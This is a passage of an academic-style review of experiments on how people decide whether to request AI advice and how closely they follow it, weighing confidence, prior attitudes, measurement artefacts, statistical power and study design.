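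This result is harder to interpret because the training changed participants' confidence ratings, which the researchers used to work out whether they or the AI were more confident. The trained group could therefore have scored higher without making different decisions. But their errors suggest that their decisions did change. They made fewer errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy and more when it was misleading, as people would if they followed whichever side was more confident.

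The evidence that training improved reliance is weaker. Under-reliance fell, but over-reliance did not change significantly. Ma and colleagues measured under-reliance as the share of final answers that were wrong when the AI was right. The trained group's first answers were also more accurate, probably because of the practice, and that greater accuracy alone would lower the share. When people's first answers differed from the AI's, the two groups' final answers were about equally accurate.

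More recent work suggests that people do not judge themselves and the AI independently. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback reduced it only partly. In a separate experiment, 184 people solving logic puzzles accepted an AI's recommendations more often when it expressed high confidence, even when the recommendations were wrong.

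If a confident AI makes people more confident in both themselves and the AI, the two effects on requests could cancel out. In the event-planning equation, raising both kinds of confidence by one standard deviation lowers the log odds of asking by only 0.04. Making an AI sound more confident might do little to increase requests. None of these experiments tested this, because participants did not choose whether to see the advice.

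PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* reports an experiment in which people became less confident when they thought their partner was a machine instead of a person, although both partners performed identically. If the same happens with generative AI, offering people its help could lower their confidence before they see any advice.

In Study 2 of the event-planning research, the boost in confidence from receiving advice did not clearly carry over to another event. Before the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, people who had received advice on the previous two were no more confident in themselves than people who had not. Their confidence in the AI did not differ significantly either. Li and colleagues did find a lasting effect, possibly because their participants kept making the same kind of judgment, whereas a camping trip and an office open house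 require different knowledge. If people do compare themselves with the AI, they may make a new comparison for each new kind of task.

These experiments make it likely that confidence influences how people use AI advice, but they provide no direct evidence that it affects whether people ask for it. To test the whole view, researchers would need to raise or lower people's confidence at random, let half of them choose whether to see the advice, and show it to the other half automatically.

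### Why general ratings did not predict reliance

People's confidence in planning four particular events should be closely related to how good they think they are at planning events. If one comparison of self and AI drives both asking for advice and relying on it, people who rate themselves as good planners should ask less often and copy less when they do ask. But none of the end-of-study ratings of the self or the AI reliably predicted reliance.

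Other studies have mixed results on whether general beliefs matter. Lee found that operators' biases towards manual or automatic control matched their general attitudes to automation. Boldt and Gilbert describe an earlier experiment in which people's confidence in an unrelated visual task predicted how many reminders they set. But in Pescetelli and colleagues' experiment, people's average confidence did not predict how often they asked for advice.

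Defenders of the view could reply that people compare themselves with the AI separately for each event. Someone who considers themselves a poor planner may have hosted dozens of dinners and feel sure about this one, so their general rating would predict their behaviour poorly. But this should also weaken the link between general ratings and requests for advice, and self-rated planning ability did predict requests. Defenders still need to explain why general beliefs would affect whether people ask for advice but not how much of it they keep.

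## The view that prior beliefs drive requests and the advice itself drives reliance

General beliefs could affect requests more than reliance because people make the two decisions with different information. Before clicking the button, the host hasn't seen the advice and can only go on what they already think of AI and of their own planning. After clicking, they have a menu, a timetable and a shopping list to read, which may be better or worse than they expected. On this view, their judgement of that particular advice largely replaces their general opinion of AI.

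Suppose two hosts rate AI advice out of 10 before seeing any, and one expects a 4 while the other expects an 8. Both then read the same dinner plan, which looks like a 7 to each of them, and give that impression three times as much weight as their expectation. The sceptic's rating becomes (4 + 3 × 7) / 4 = 6.25, and the enthusiast's becomes (8 + 3 × 7) / 4 = 7.25. The initial four-point gap could easily decide who requests advice, but the remaining one-point gap would make little difference to how much of the plan each host keeps.

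Prior beliefs still matter a little in this example, so the view is consistent with a weak link between attitudes and reliance, which the event-planning study could have missed. People with firm beliefs should also change their minds less. For example, if the sceptic gave equal weight to what they expected and what they read, the new rating would be only 5.5.

This view explains the results for beliefs about AI more easily than those for beliefs about oneself, because a host who reads an AI's dinner plan learns much more about the AI's planning ability than about their own. Yet self-rated planning ability also predicted requests but not reliance. Defenders can reply that people compare the AI's list with the one they would have written and notice steps they would have forgotten. Colombatto and colleagues found that plans by people who asked for advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer,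 compared with 27% for those who declined it, so even a confident planner may have seen something useful in the advice.

### Trust before and after experience

In research on automation, Merritt and Ilgen (2008) similarly separated *dispositional trust*, a person's general tendency to trust machines before using a particular one, from trust based on experience with that machine. A driver who trusts navigation apps in general may stop trusting one that keeps leading to closed roads. If the two-judgement view is right, dispositional trust should mainly affect whether people ask an unfamiliar AI for advice, and experience-based trust should mainly affect how much of the advice they use.

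The event-planning study offers some evidence that earlier opinions of the AI have less influence once people read its advice. Participants rated their confidence again after each plan, and those who had declined the advice rated the AI by imagining that they had used it. Among people who declined, a one-standard-deviation difference in confidence in the AI before the event corresponded to a difference of 0.63 afterwards, compared with 0.45 among people who asked. For confidence in oneself, the figure was higher among people who asked (0.75) than among people who declined (0.55). We would expect both results if reading advice teaches people about the AI and planning alone teaches them about themselves.

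These figures don't prove that reading the advice caused the change, because participants chose whether to see it. Those who asked also tended to be confident in the AI already, and people who start near the top of a seven-point scale have little room to raise their ratings. In any case, 0.45 is well above zero, so people who had thought better of the AI before reading its advice still tended to think better of it afterwards.

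Usage frequency fits this view less well. If the beliefs and experience people had before the study mainly affected requests, frequent users of generative AI should have asked for advice more often. But usage frequency was weakly linked with reliance and not clearly linked with requests. Perhaps frequent users had already learned that AI text needs little editing, which would affect what they did with the advice more than whether they wanted it.

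### Investors who preferred a human adviser

People who prefer a human adviser might still follow an AI if they judge the advice once they see it. Musso and Kappes tested this in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* with an investment game in which participants' decisions affected their pay. Participants first rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). In each round, they chose how much to invest, saw advice from either an AI or a human, and made a final choice. The first experiment had 138 participants and 32 rounds, and the second had 578 participants and 26 rounds.

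In Musso and Kappes's first experiment, participants leaned slightly towards human advice (average 56.78) but used advice from the two sources about equally (average weight of advice 0.43). The second experiment replicated these results. Musso and Kappes also found that different psychological factors predicted preference and use. They suggest that people compare advisers when they express a preference, but not when they use advice.

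Musso (2024), in a conference abstract with the same main title, concludes from the two experiments that preferring advice and using it are independent. This conclusion is too strong, because people with strong preferences did make more use of their preferred source, as expected if firm beliefs change less when people read the advice. The average preference was less than seven points from indifference, so most people may have had no strong preference to act on. The second experiment could also have missed a small difference between the sources. If half of the 578 people saw each source, it had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations.

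*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three paid experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. Merkle's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations, which fits the view that prior beliefs drive requests and the advice itself drives reliance.

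Merkle also found that ChatGPT's advantage shrank when participants could see how their investments were doing, and argues that this information distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. This makes sense if participants had been following ChatGPT because its recommendations looked good. However, people might also choose the professional but follow ChatGPT more because the professional was the more familiar choice, whatever they thought of the AI's likely quality.

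People seem to trust hypothetical advice less when AI is involved. In *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, Verdickt (2024) reports on 3,600 people in the United States who imagined getting stock market advice from human experts, an AI or both together. They were generally less likely to follow advice that involved AI, though not everyone distrusted it. With no real money at stake, they had less reason to examine a recommendation closely, so their opinion of AI may have mattered more.

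Not all the evidence on real decisions agrees. In a London School of Economics dissertation, Roberts had 384 people make investment decisions using the judge-advisor system. They gave more weight to advice labelled as human, but only when the advice was to invest less than they had first chosen. Both the content of the advice and its label therefore mattered. Because this is a student dissertation and it conflicts with larger experiments, it is a reason for caution more than a refutation.

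A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* poses a broader challenge. It found a strong preference for human advice when people had to decide whether to follow it, but not when they evaluated it as bystanders. Under the two-judgement view, the source should matter less when people decide whether to follow advice, because that decision is closer to reliance. The experiments by Musso and Kappes and by Merkle are better evidence on reliance because they measured what people did with real recommendations, but they all concern investing. Beliefs about AI may be harder to set aside in other kinds of decisions.

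### Preferring an adviser and requesting advice

Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, also found that people's preferences for a source of advice did not affect how persuasive the advice was. Participants in two studies predicted geopolitical events. They preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they preferred a hybrid of the two on both subjects.

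People responded mainly to the distance between the advice and their own forecast, and to the adviser's relative confidence. A forecaster who thinks an election upset has a 30% chance can't know that the adviser will say 60% until the advice appears. This pattern is good evidence that people use information they get only on seeing the advice, but weaker evidence that they judge how good the advice is, since neither distance nor confidence guarantees accuracy. Himmelstein (2022), in *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*, summarises three earlier studies in which people revised their forecasts only about half the time, even though following the advice would have made them more accurate on average.

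Preferring one adviser to another is different from requesting advice. Musso and Kappes asked people which adviser they would rather have, as did Himmelstein and Budescu, while the event planners chose between the AI's advice and no advice. A host who would much rather ask a caterer may still request the AI's advice when no caterer is available, and a host who prefers AI to any caterer may not want help at all. The investment and forecasting results therefore show that a preference between advisers had little effect on reliance, but they can't show that it would have predicted requests.

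In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), forecasters chose an adviser and requested its advice before deciding whether to revise their predictions. They tended to choose hybrid advisers when available, but they revised their forecasts in the same way whichever source they had chosen. When advice cost something, they were more selective about requesting it, and their accuracy improved more when they did.

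These results support the two-judgement view less than they seem to. Everyone got advice from the source they had picked, so we would see equal revision even if people gave extra weight to whichever adviser they preferred. To test whether preference affects reliance, researchers have to give some people an adviser they did not want, as Musso and Kappes did.

Differences in method may explain some contradictory findings about AI and other algorithms. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets note that learning how forecasts turned out made people favour human forecasts in some experiments and algorithmic ones in others. They suggest the results may differ because one set of experiments asked which forecast people preferred and the other measured how they took advice.

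### Whether people judge what they read

If prior opinions matter less after people see the advice, people may be evaluating it, or they may be accepting whatever is in front of them. In the event-planning study, everyone who asked about the dinner got the same advice, apart from its format. Differences in reliance between hosts must therefore have come from how they judged the advice, how much effort they wanted to make, or how much they had already decided, not from differences in the quality of the text.

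The missing steps suggest that many participants didn't read critically. The step that the researchers had deleted from the advice appeared in 30% of the plans by people who declined advice, but in only 15% of the plans by people who asked for it. If readers had checked the advice against their own knowledge, they should have been at least as likely to include the step as people planning alone. Colombatto and colleagues treat this result with caution because most of the unaided plans also lacked the step. It still fits badly with the idea that people replace their general beliefs with a careful assessment of the advice.

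People who followed the advice more closely rated the AI higher afterwards. At an average level of prior confidence, people whose plan was identical to the advice rated the AI 0.59 standard deviations higher than people whose plan had no similarity to it. People may have copied text they had judged to be good. But they gave the rating after submitting the plan, and someone who has just submitted an AI's work has a motive to believe it was good. The study did not ask people to rate the advice between reading it and using it, which is when, on this view, they would judge it.

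Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, measured participants' beliefs about the quality of advice more directly. In a task that paid for correct guesses, advice changed participants' guesses regardless of how good they believed it to be. If people use AI advice in the same way, the advice drives reliance for some reason other than their opinion of it.

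An experiment on investment funds also supports this view. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest, even though knowing about that interest should have made people more suspicious before the conversation began.

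The results of Greubel and colleagues partly support the view. People's beliefs about the source mattered little compared with what the chatbot told them, but many people could not tell good advice from bad. The view would therefore be easier to defend without the claim that people make a considered second judgement. Once people see the advice, its detail, its confident tone or the ease of copying it may influence them, so that their earlier opinions matter less.

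### Confidence from before the advice appeared

Even that version does not easily explain why participants' confidence for each event, which they rated before seeing the advice for it, still predicted how closely they followed the advice. If reading the text replaces earlier beliefs, those ratings should predict reliance poorly.

Part of the answer may be that these ratings already reflected participants' experience with the AI's advice during the study. By the third event, a participant could have read two pieces of advice from the same AI, so confidence in its help with the camping trip would partly reflect the quality of its dinner plan. Only the rating before the first event was free of this influence. Since the order of events was random and the data are public, researchers could check whether that first rating predicts reliance on the first event's advice. If it does, experience during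 the study can't be the whole explanation.

The event-level results also fit this view better than they first seem to. Confidence in the AI was much more clearly linked to requests than to reliance, whereas self-confidence was clearly linked to both. Advice is evidence about the AI, so it should mainly displace beliefs about the AI. However, the difference may also arise because people with little confidence in the AI often didn't ask for advice, so the researchers could measure reliance only among people with a narrower range of opinions about the AI.

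Self-confidence remains a problem for this view, because hosts who felt sure of themselves before seeing the AI's plan kept less of it. What they believed beforehand still mattered after they read the plan. Defenders of the view can treat self-confidence as a belief that advice does little to change. But then they can't also argue that general self-rated planning ability failed to predict reliance because people revise their opinion of themselves as they read.

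General attitudes to AI can also matter after people have seen its guidance. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Those with more positive attitudes to AI did worse, but only when their guidance came from an AI rather than from humans. The experiment measured accuracy, not reliance, but attitudes probably affected how people used the AI's guidance, since the link appeared only with that guidance. General attitudes may therefore matter in other tasks even if they make no detectable difference to a dinner plan.

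### Specific and general attitudes

Attitude research suggests a rival explanation that doesn't depend on what people learn from the advice. In the 1970s, the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts a behaviour best when both concern the same action, object, setting and time. A host's opinion of AI in general is therefore a poor guide to whether they will copy an AI's menu for Saturday's dinner, and their opinion of doing so should be a better one.

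This easily explains why confidence in planning a particular event predicted reliance when the end-of-study ratings did not. It also fits Musso and Kappes's finding, in the second investment experiment, that people's intentions to take the advice predicted their use of it better than their preference between advisers did. The researchers measured use of the advice, which is what the intentions were about, and never let participants choose between advisers.

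The ratings that predicted requests also fit this view. The two clear predictors, and a third rating that narrowly missed significance, were about event planning or these particular events. Broader ratings, such as comfort, did not detectably improve the prediction. The fit is imperfect, because the question about feeling in control also mentioned event planning but did not predict requests.

But specificity alone doesn't explain why the same ratings didn't predict reliance. "How good do you think you are at planning events?" is no more specific to clicking a button to ask for advice than to copying a menu. Supporters of this explanation would have to argue that the questions happened to match the decision to ask more closely than the decision to copy. That is possible, since none asked how people felt about submitting a plan written largely by an AI. A simpler explanation, on the two-judgement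 view, is that people had already seen the advice when they decided how much to copy.

Researchers could separate the explanations by keeping the questions equally specific and varying only whether people have seen the advice when they decide how much to use it. Suppose hosts estimate what a dinner will cost, then rate AI in general and its ability to estimate the cost of this dinner. Half of them decide how far to move towards the AI's estimate (for example, 40% of the way) before seeing it, and the other half decide after seeing it. Everyone gets advice, so differences between people who ask for it and people who don't can't distort the comparison.

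If seeing the advice weakens prior beliefs, both ratings should predict the weight people choose in advance much better than the weight they choose after seeing the estimate. If specificity matters instead, the rating for this dinner should predict better than the general one, and by about the same amount in both groups. A dinner budget gives people less to read than a full plan, so a weak effect of seeing the estimate would not settle the question for longer texts. In that case, researchers could repeat the comparison with written plans, asking half of the hosts to commit in advance to how much of the AI's text they will keep.

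## The view that the difference comes from how it was measured

The way Colombatto and colleagues measured attitudes and behaviour could make attitudes seem to predict requests for advice but not reliance on it, even if attitudes mattered equally for both. The last two views may therefore have little to explain.

### Ratings that came after the task

People rated the AI and themselves after planning all four events, so their behaviour could have shaped their ratings. The problem is worst for the question about how much the AI had helped in this experiment, which had the largest coefficient. Someone who never clicked the button got no help and could hardly give a high rating. The confidence questions after each event came with an instruction for people who had not used the AI to imagine that they had, but the helpfulness question did not.

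Suppose six hosts begin with the same opinion of AI. How often they ask for advice depends only on how tired they are, and everyone who gets advice finds it equally useful.

| Host | Events with a request | Rating of how far the AI helped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 1 |
| B | 50% | 5 |
| C | 75% | 5 |
| D | 75% | 5 |
| E | 100% | 5 |
| F | 100% | 5 |

Hosts B to F asked on 80% of events on average and rated the AI four points higher than host A. In a regression, the share of events on which hosts asked rises by 80 / 4 = 20 percentage points for each rating point, although nobody's opinion of the AI affected whether they asked. The link disappears when host A is excluded.

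This could account for most of the real coefficient of 8.85. The 184 people who asked at least once did so on about 87.5% of events. Suppose their ratings averaged 5, with a standard deviation of 1.5 and no link to how often they asked. If the 16 people who never asked all answered 1, the slope would be about 7.9. If they all answered 3, it would be about 5.4. This calculation leaves out the other nine ratings and assumes that the coefficient is per scale point, but it shows how much a few people can affect the slope. Researchers could check by refitting the regression without those 16 people.

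In Study 2, receiving advice changed people's opinions of the AI. Among people with average prior confidence, those randomly assigned to receive advice ended up 0.24 standard deviations more confident in the AI than those who planned alone. Advice can raise confidence even when it is bad. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, confidence rose from 30% to 76% when AI advice was available, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

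The best reply is that this increase may fade too quickly to affect a general rating. In Study 2, it did not clearly carry over to the fourth event. But the p value for carry-over in confidence in the AI was .068, so a modest effect is still possible. Most people in Study 1 also saw advice on all four events instead of two, and answered the final questions soon after reading the last piece of advice.

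Collecting ratings at the end of the study may have exaggerated the link between helpfulness and requests, but it doesn't readily explain why the links with reliance were so weak. In both studies, people who copied more became more confident in the AI. If such experiences had strongly shaped the final ratings, those ratings should have been linked with reliance too, but none of them reliably was.

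The objection is weaker still for self-rated planning ability. Event-level self-confidence, which people rated before they saw the button, predicted requests in the same direction, so the timing of the later ability rating is unlikely to have created the whole link, though it could have strengthened it. In Study 1, after accounting for earlier confidence, people who declined advice finished the event 0.19 standard deviations more self-confident than people who asked for it. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that those who declined may have been justifying their choice, or may have learned that they could manage alone. In Study 2, where nobody had a choice, people who planned alone showed no such advantage in self-confidence.

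Surveys that measure attitudes and AI use at the same time have a similar problem, which *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) acknowledges in its own analysis of national data. Repeated measurements help. In *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, Chinese design students kept diaries over 14 teaching days. They felt slightly more capable on days after they had used AI more than usual (β = 0.043), and they used AI slightly more on days after they had felt more capable than usual (β = 0.059). Both effects are tiny, but they suggest that each can influence the other.

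### People whose reliance nobody could measure

The reliance measure covers only the 184 people who asked at least once. If people who dislike AI ask only when they badly need help, those who do ask may copy its advice as much as enthusiasts do, and the link between attitudes and reliance will look weaker than it is.

Suppose half of a group of hosts like AI and half dislike it, and in each half, 50% need help with the dinner. If everyone saw the advice, their plans would have these similarity scores:

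| | Needs help | Doesn't need help |
|---|---|---|
| Likes AI | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Dislikes AI | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Hosts who like AI would average 0.8 and those who dislike it 0.6, a gap of 0.2. Suppose the hosts are now given a button, and those who dislike AI and don't need help never click it. The remaining hosts who dislike AI would average 0.7, and the gap would shrink to 0.1.

People who don't seek advice can also be the ones it would influence most. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, ran a randomised trial of software that helps older Americans choose prescription drug insurance. Access to the version that recommended plans raised the share who switched plans by 10 percentage points. But the people the researchers expected to respond most were the least likely to sign up for the trial. Among those who did sign up, people who chose to use the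 software were at least 7 points more likely to switch than the others even without its help, a selection effect almost as large as the effect of the software.

In the event-planning study, however, only 8% of people never asked AI for advice. If the group above had 200 hosts, and 16 of the 50 who dislike AI and don't need help never asked, the gap would shrink only from 0.2 to 0.18. Selection this small could weaken a link but would not hide a strong one.

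The problem is somewhat larger than that, because people who asked for advice on some events declined it on others. This adds about 92 missing measurements to the 64 from people who never asked, so almost a fifth of the events have no measure of reliance. If people skipped the events they felt sure about, their average reliance comes from the events where they felt least sure, and is a poor guide to how they would have treated advice on the rest.

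### Little room for differences

A rating can't predict differences in behaviour if people behave alike. Of the 200 people, 126 always asked for advice, so all the variation below the maximum comes from the other 74. Reliance has a similar problem, since 53% of the plans written after a request were more than 80% similar to the advice. One host may score 0.85 and another 0.95 only because the first deleted a heading. A linear regression gives that difference the same weight as one between 0.35 and 0.45, which might separate a host who borrowed a few ideas from one who borrowed many.

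Responses to numerical advice bunch in the same way. In *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) note that weights of advice cluster at 0 (declining the advice) and 1 (adopting it). Their model first predicts whether someone declines, adopts or compromises, and then how far those who compromise move, so a predictor can matter at one stage but not the other.

Himmelstein and Budescu used this model to reanalyse an experiment by Logg and colleagues (2019), in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm. The difference arose because people adopted the algorithm's answer outright more often, not because those who compromised moved further towards it. In their own forecasting data, they also found greater use of algorithmic advice on long-range forecasts, which they had missed in their earlier analysis. An attitude's effect could be hidden in the same way in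 the event-planning study if the attitude affects whether people paste in the whole plan but not how much they edit it.

But bunching should weaken the links with requests at least as much. 63% of people have exactly the same score for requests, yet two ratings still predicted requests. Confidence before each event also predicted reliance despite all the copying, so reliance varied enough to reveal some links, although that analysis used several plans per person. Restricted variation is a reason to expect weak results in general, but not a good reason to expect them only for reliance.

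### Links too weak to detect

The study needed 193 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation of 0.20. Only 184 people had a reliance score, and the regression used ten ratings at once, which lowers the chance a little further. The figures below are approximate.

| True partial correlation with reliance | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92% |
| 0.20 | 76% |
| 0.15 | 51% |
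| 0.10 | 26% |

The partial correlations with requests were about 0.25 in size. The study would probably have detected an equally strong link with reliance, but could easily have missed one about half as strong.

Even this may be too generous, because statistically significant estimates tend to be too large, especially in small samples (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*). If the true correlations of planning ability with requests and with reliance are both 0.18, a study of this size would miss the link with reliance about a third of the time.

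The event-planning study could have missed links with reliance of the size that other experiments have found. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people with more AI literacy were more likely to side with a conversational AI against experts (β = 0.176, p = .008). If the corresponding partial correlation were about the same size, the event-planning study would have had roughly a 65% chance of detecting it.

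In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), by contrast, people's trust in an AI and their intention to depend on it correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations. The event-planning study would almost certainly have detected a link that strong. But the scale in the newer experiment measures intentions, which are close to the behaviour itself, and it combines several questions, while the event planners answered only one question about each attitude. A single answer contains more chance error, which makes any correlation look weaker.

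To show that attitudes do not matter for reliance, researchers would have to show that any link is negligibly small. In an *equivalence test*, they set a range around zero in advance and check whether the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside it. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and the Responsible Use of Generative AI*, which surveyed university students in Peru, used a range from −0.10 to 0.10 for two effects that were not statistically significant. The interval for one effect was −0.063 to 0.023, so the researchers could call it equivalent to zero. The interval for the other was −0.010 to 0.102, which extends just past the range, so they could say only that they had not detected an effect.

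With 184 people and ten ratings, the interval for a partial correlation extends about 0.12 on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of exactly zero would fail a test with limits of ±0.10. Researchers would need about 860 people for an 80% chance of passing the test if the true correlation were zero.

### A difference that nobody tested

One result was statistically significant and the other was not, but that does not show that the two differ, even if both were measured perfectly. Gelman and Stern (2006) make this point in the title of their paper, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

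Gelman gives an example in a blog post with almost the same title. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is significant (p = .012) and the second is not. The difference between them is 15, but its standard error is √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so chance could easily have produced it.

The same arithmetic applies to self-rated planning ability. Its partial correlation with requests was about −0.25. Colombatto and colleagues don't report its correlation with reliance, but because every p value was above .063, it can't have been much stronger than 0.14 in either direction. If it was −0.14, the p value for the difference between the two correlations would be about .26. If it was zero, the p value would be about .01. The difference is significant only if the correlation with reliance was weaker than about −0.05, or positive.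 This calculation treats the two correlations as coming from different people, which makes the test too strict if people who ask more often also copy more. Even so, the claim depends on a correlation that the paper doesn't report.

The reported results are also compatible with a large true difference between the two correlations. But finding a link in one case and not in the other doesn't show that the link is stronger in the first.

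### An analysis that would answer the objections

Researchers could measure attitudes before anyone sees the button, but asking people how good they are at planning events may make them think about their ability when they decide whether to ask for advice. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023) analyse this trade-off in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. They describe an experiment in Kenya that tested whether a campaign speech about land won more support from people who felt insecure about their land rights. Asking about land rights first could change how people heard the speech, but if the question came afterwards, the speech could change their answers. The experimenters therefore randomly varied when they asked.

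A separate survey a week or two before the task would be a practical compromise. Blackwell and colleagues cite a comparison by Sheagley and Clifford in which measuring attitudes in an earlier survey gave similar results to measuring them just before the experiment. That is reassuring, but the comparison concerned political experiments, and some priming effects last for weeks.

Researchers could then fit a *two-part model*, with one equation for whether people ask and another for how closely they follow the advice:

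log odds of asking = a + b × (own ability) + c × (AI capability)

similarity after asking = d + e × (own ability) + f × (AI capability)

Stata's *Hurdle models* contrasts this approach with the older tobit model, which uses the same equation for both parts. Economists also use hurdle models for decisions outside psychology. In *More empirical evidence on the adoption of chick peas in Western Australia*, Abadi Ghadim, Burton and Pannell modelled separately whether farmers intended to grow chick peas and how much land they would plant with them. A farmer may have different reasons for trying a crop than for planting a large area, just as a host may have different reasons for clicking a button than for copying a menu.

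Colombatto and colleagues' two regressions already resemble a hurdle model, which doesn't remove selection by itself. According to TStat's guide, hurdle models assume that the unexplained parts of the two equations are unrelated. That assumption fails if, for example, a dread of giving dinners that no rating captures makes hosts more likely both to ask for advice and to copy all of it.

One remedy is to ask everyone whether they want advice and then show it to a random half, whatever they answered, so that researchers can also measure reliance among people who declined. Another is to randomly vary something that affects whether people ask for advice but not whether they copy it, such as how prominent the advice button is.

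The final step is to compare the coefficients directly. Since asking and similarity have different units, researchers would first have to put them on a common scale, for example with partial correlations. They could then draw thousands of new samples from the original participants, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the difference between the two correlations each time. The claim is well supported if 95% of the differences lie on one side of zero and well away from it, but not if they straddle zero. Researchers would need roughly 660 people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.25 from one of 0.10, or somewhat fewer if those who ask often also copy more.

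*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a direct comparison of this kind. People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, with the odds falling by 42% for each point on a five-point scale. The researchers tested whether this link between confidence and switching differed between two kinds of support, and found no sign of a difference. But the study had only 27 participants, and the confidence interval for the ratio between the two links ran from 0.56 to 1.59, so there was too little data to tell whether the links differed.

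### What the Study 2 data could show

Some of this work can be done without a new experiment, because the data from Study 2 are public. Researchers could test whether end-of-study ratings predict reliance among the 146 people who received advice at random. Selection would not affect this regression, and bunching would affect it less, since only 25% of these people's plans were more than 80% similar to the advice. If attitudes predicted reliance in this group, selection and bunching would become more likely explanations for the weak results in Study 1. A null result would be harder to interpret, because with 146 people the chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.20 is only about 65%.

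The same data allow a better test of the timing objection. Random assignment makes the people who received advice similar, on average, to the 154 who planned alone. If those who received advice gave higher ratings of how good AI is at planning events, or different ratings of their own planning, the advice probably caused the difference. With groups of this size, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. It doesn't work for the helpfulness question, because people who received no advice had no help to rate. Study 2 also can't show whether any rating predicts requests for advice better than it predicts reliance, since nobody in it could ask for advice.

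## The view that circumstances matter more than attitudes

In Study 1 of the event-planning research, everyone had the same advice button and box to paste into. With these conditions held constant, attitudes had a good chance of predicting behaviour, but the two clear predictors of requests were only modest. Conditions vary far more outside the laboratory, where one host may find an AI summary at the top of the search results while another would have to open an account and pay for AI advice.

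On this view, such circumstances affect whether people get AI advice, and how much of it they use, more than their opinion of AI does. A sceptical host will probably read a dinner plan that is already on the screen, and pasting it in takes less work than writing another. An enthusiastic host may not bother with AI if asking takes longer than planning the dinner. This could also explain why attitudes did not reliably predict reliance. Many people may have pasted the finished plan into the empty box beside it because that was easier than writing their own, whatever they thought of AI.

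The view also has an advantage in evidence. Researchers can assign circumstances at random, which is much harder to do with attitudes.

### Film questions with wrong answers

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. In Study 1a, those with access to AI could send each question to a live chatbot, which failed to respond about 10% of the time. From Study 1b on, the researchers instead showed them one of three stored answers from the same model, chosen at random. In Studies 2 to 4, the researchers also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

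| Study | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: advice on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: advice on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: advice on request | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: same, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: advice on request | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: same, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
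| 4: advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: same, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to AI almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. People answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. With no money at stake, accuracy across Studies 2 to 4 was two thirds lower with AI (9.2%) than without it (27.5%). In Study 2, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 with no money at stake, and from 38 to 74 with money at stake.

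The AI's stored answers suggest how closely people followed its advice. Two of the 18, a green turtle and a football team in white, contained something the researchers accepted as correct. Someone who copied every answer would score about 11% on average, or 6% if the coders rejected the white uniform because the AI had added dark blue trim. People with access to AI scored between 7% and 11% when no money was at stake, about what they would have scored by copying every answer.

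Study 4 differed from Study 3 only in that participants could not choose whether to receive advice, and the results were very similar. This may be because participants in Study 3 had asked for advice on 88% of questions when no money was at stake.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's deference to the AI can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because its advice was usually wrong. But participants couldn't have known that this AI was so unreliable. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone used to such models could reasonably expect a correct answer. If most participants did expect one, the AI's availability had a large effect partly because of an attitude they shared. The researchers report no measures of attitudes or other traits. They also leave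 open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer once they had one, or were swayed by its fluency.

### How incentives changed asking and following

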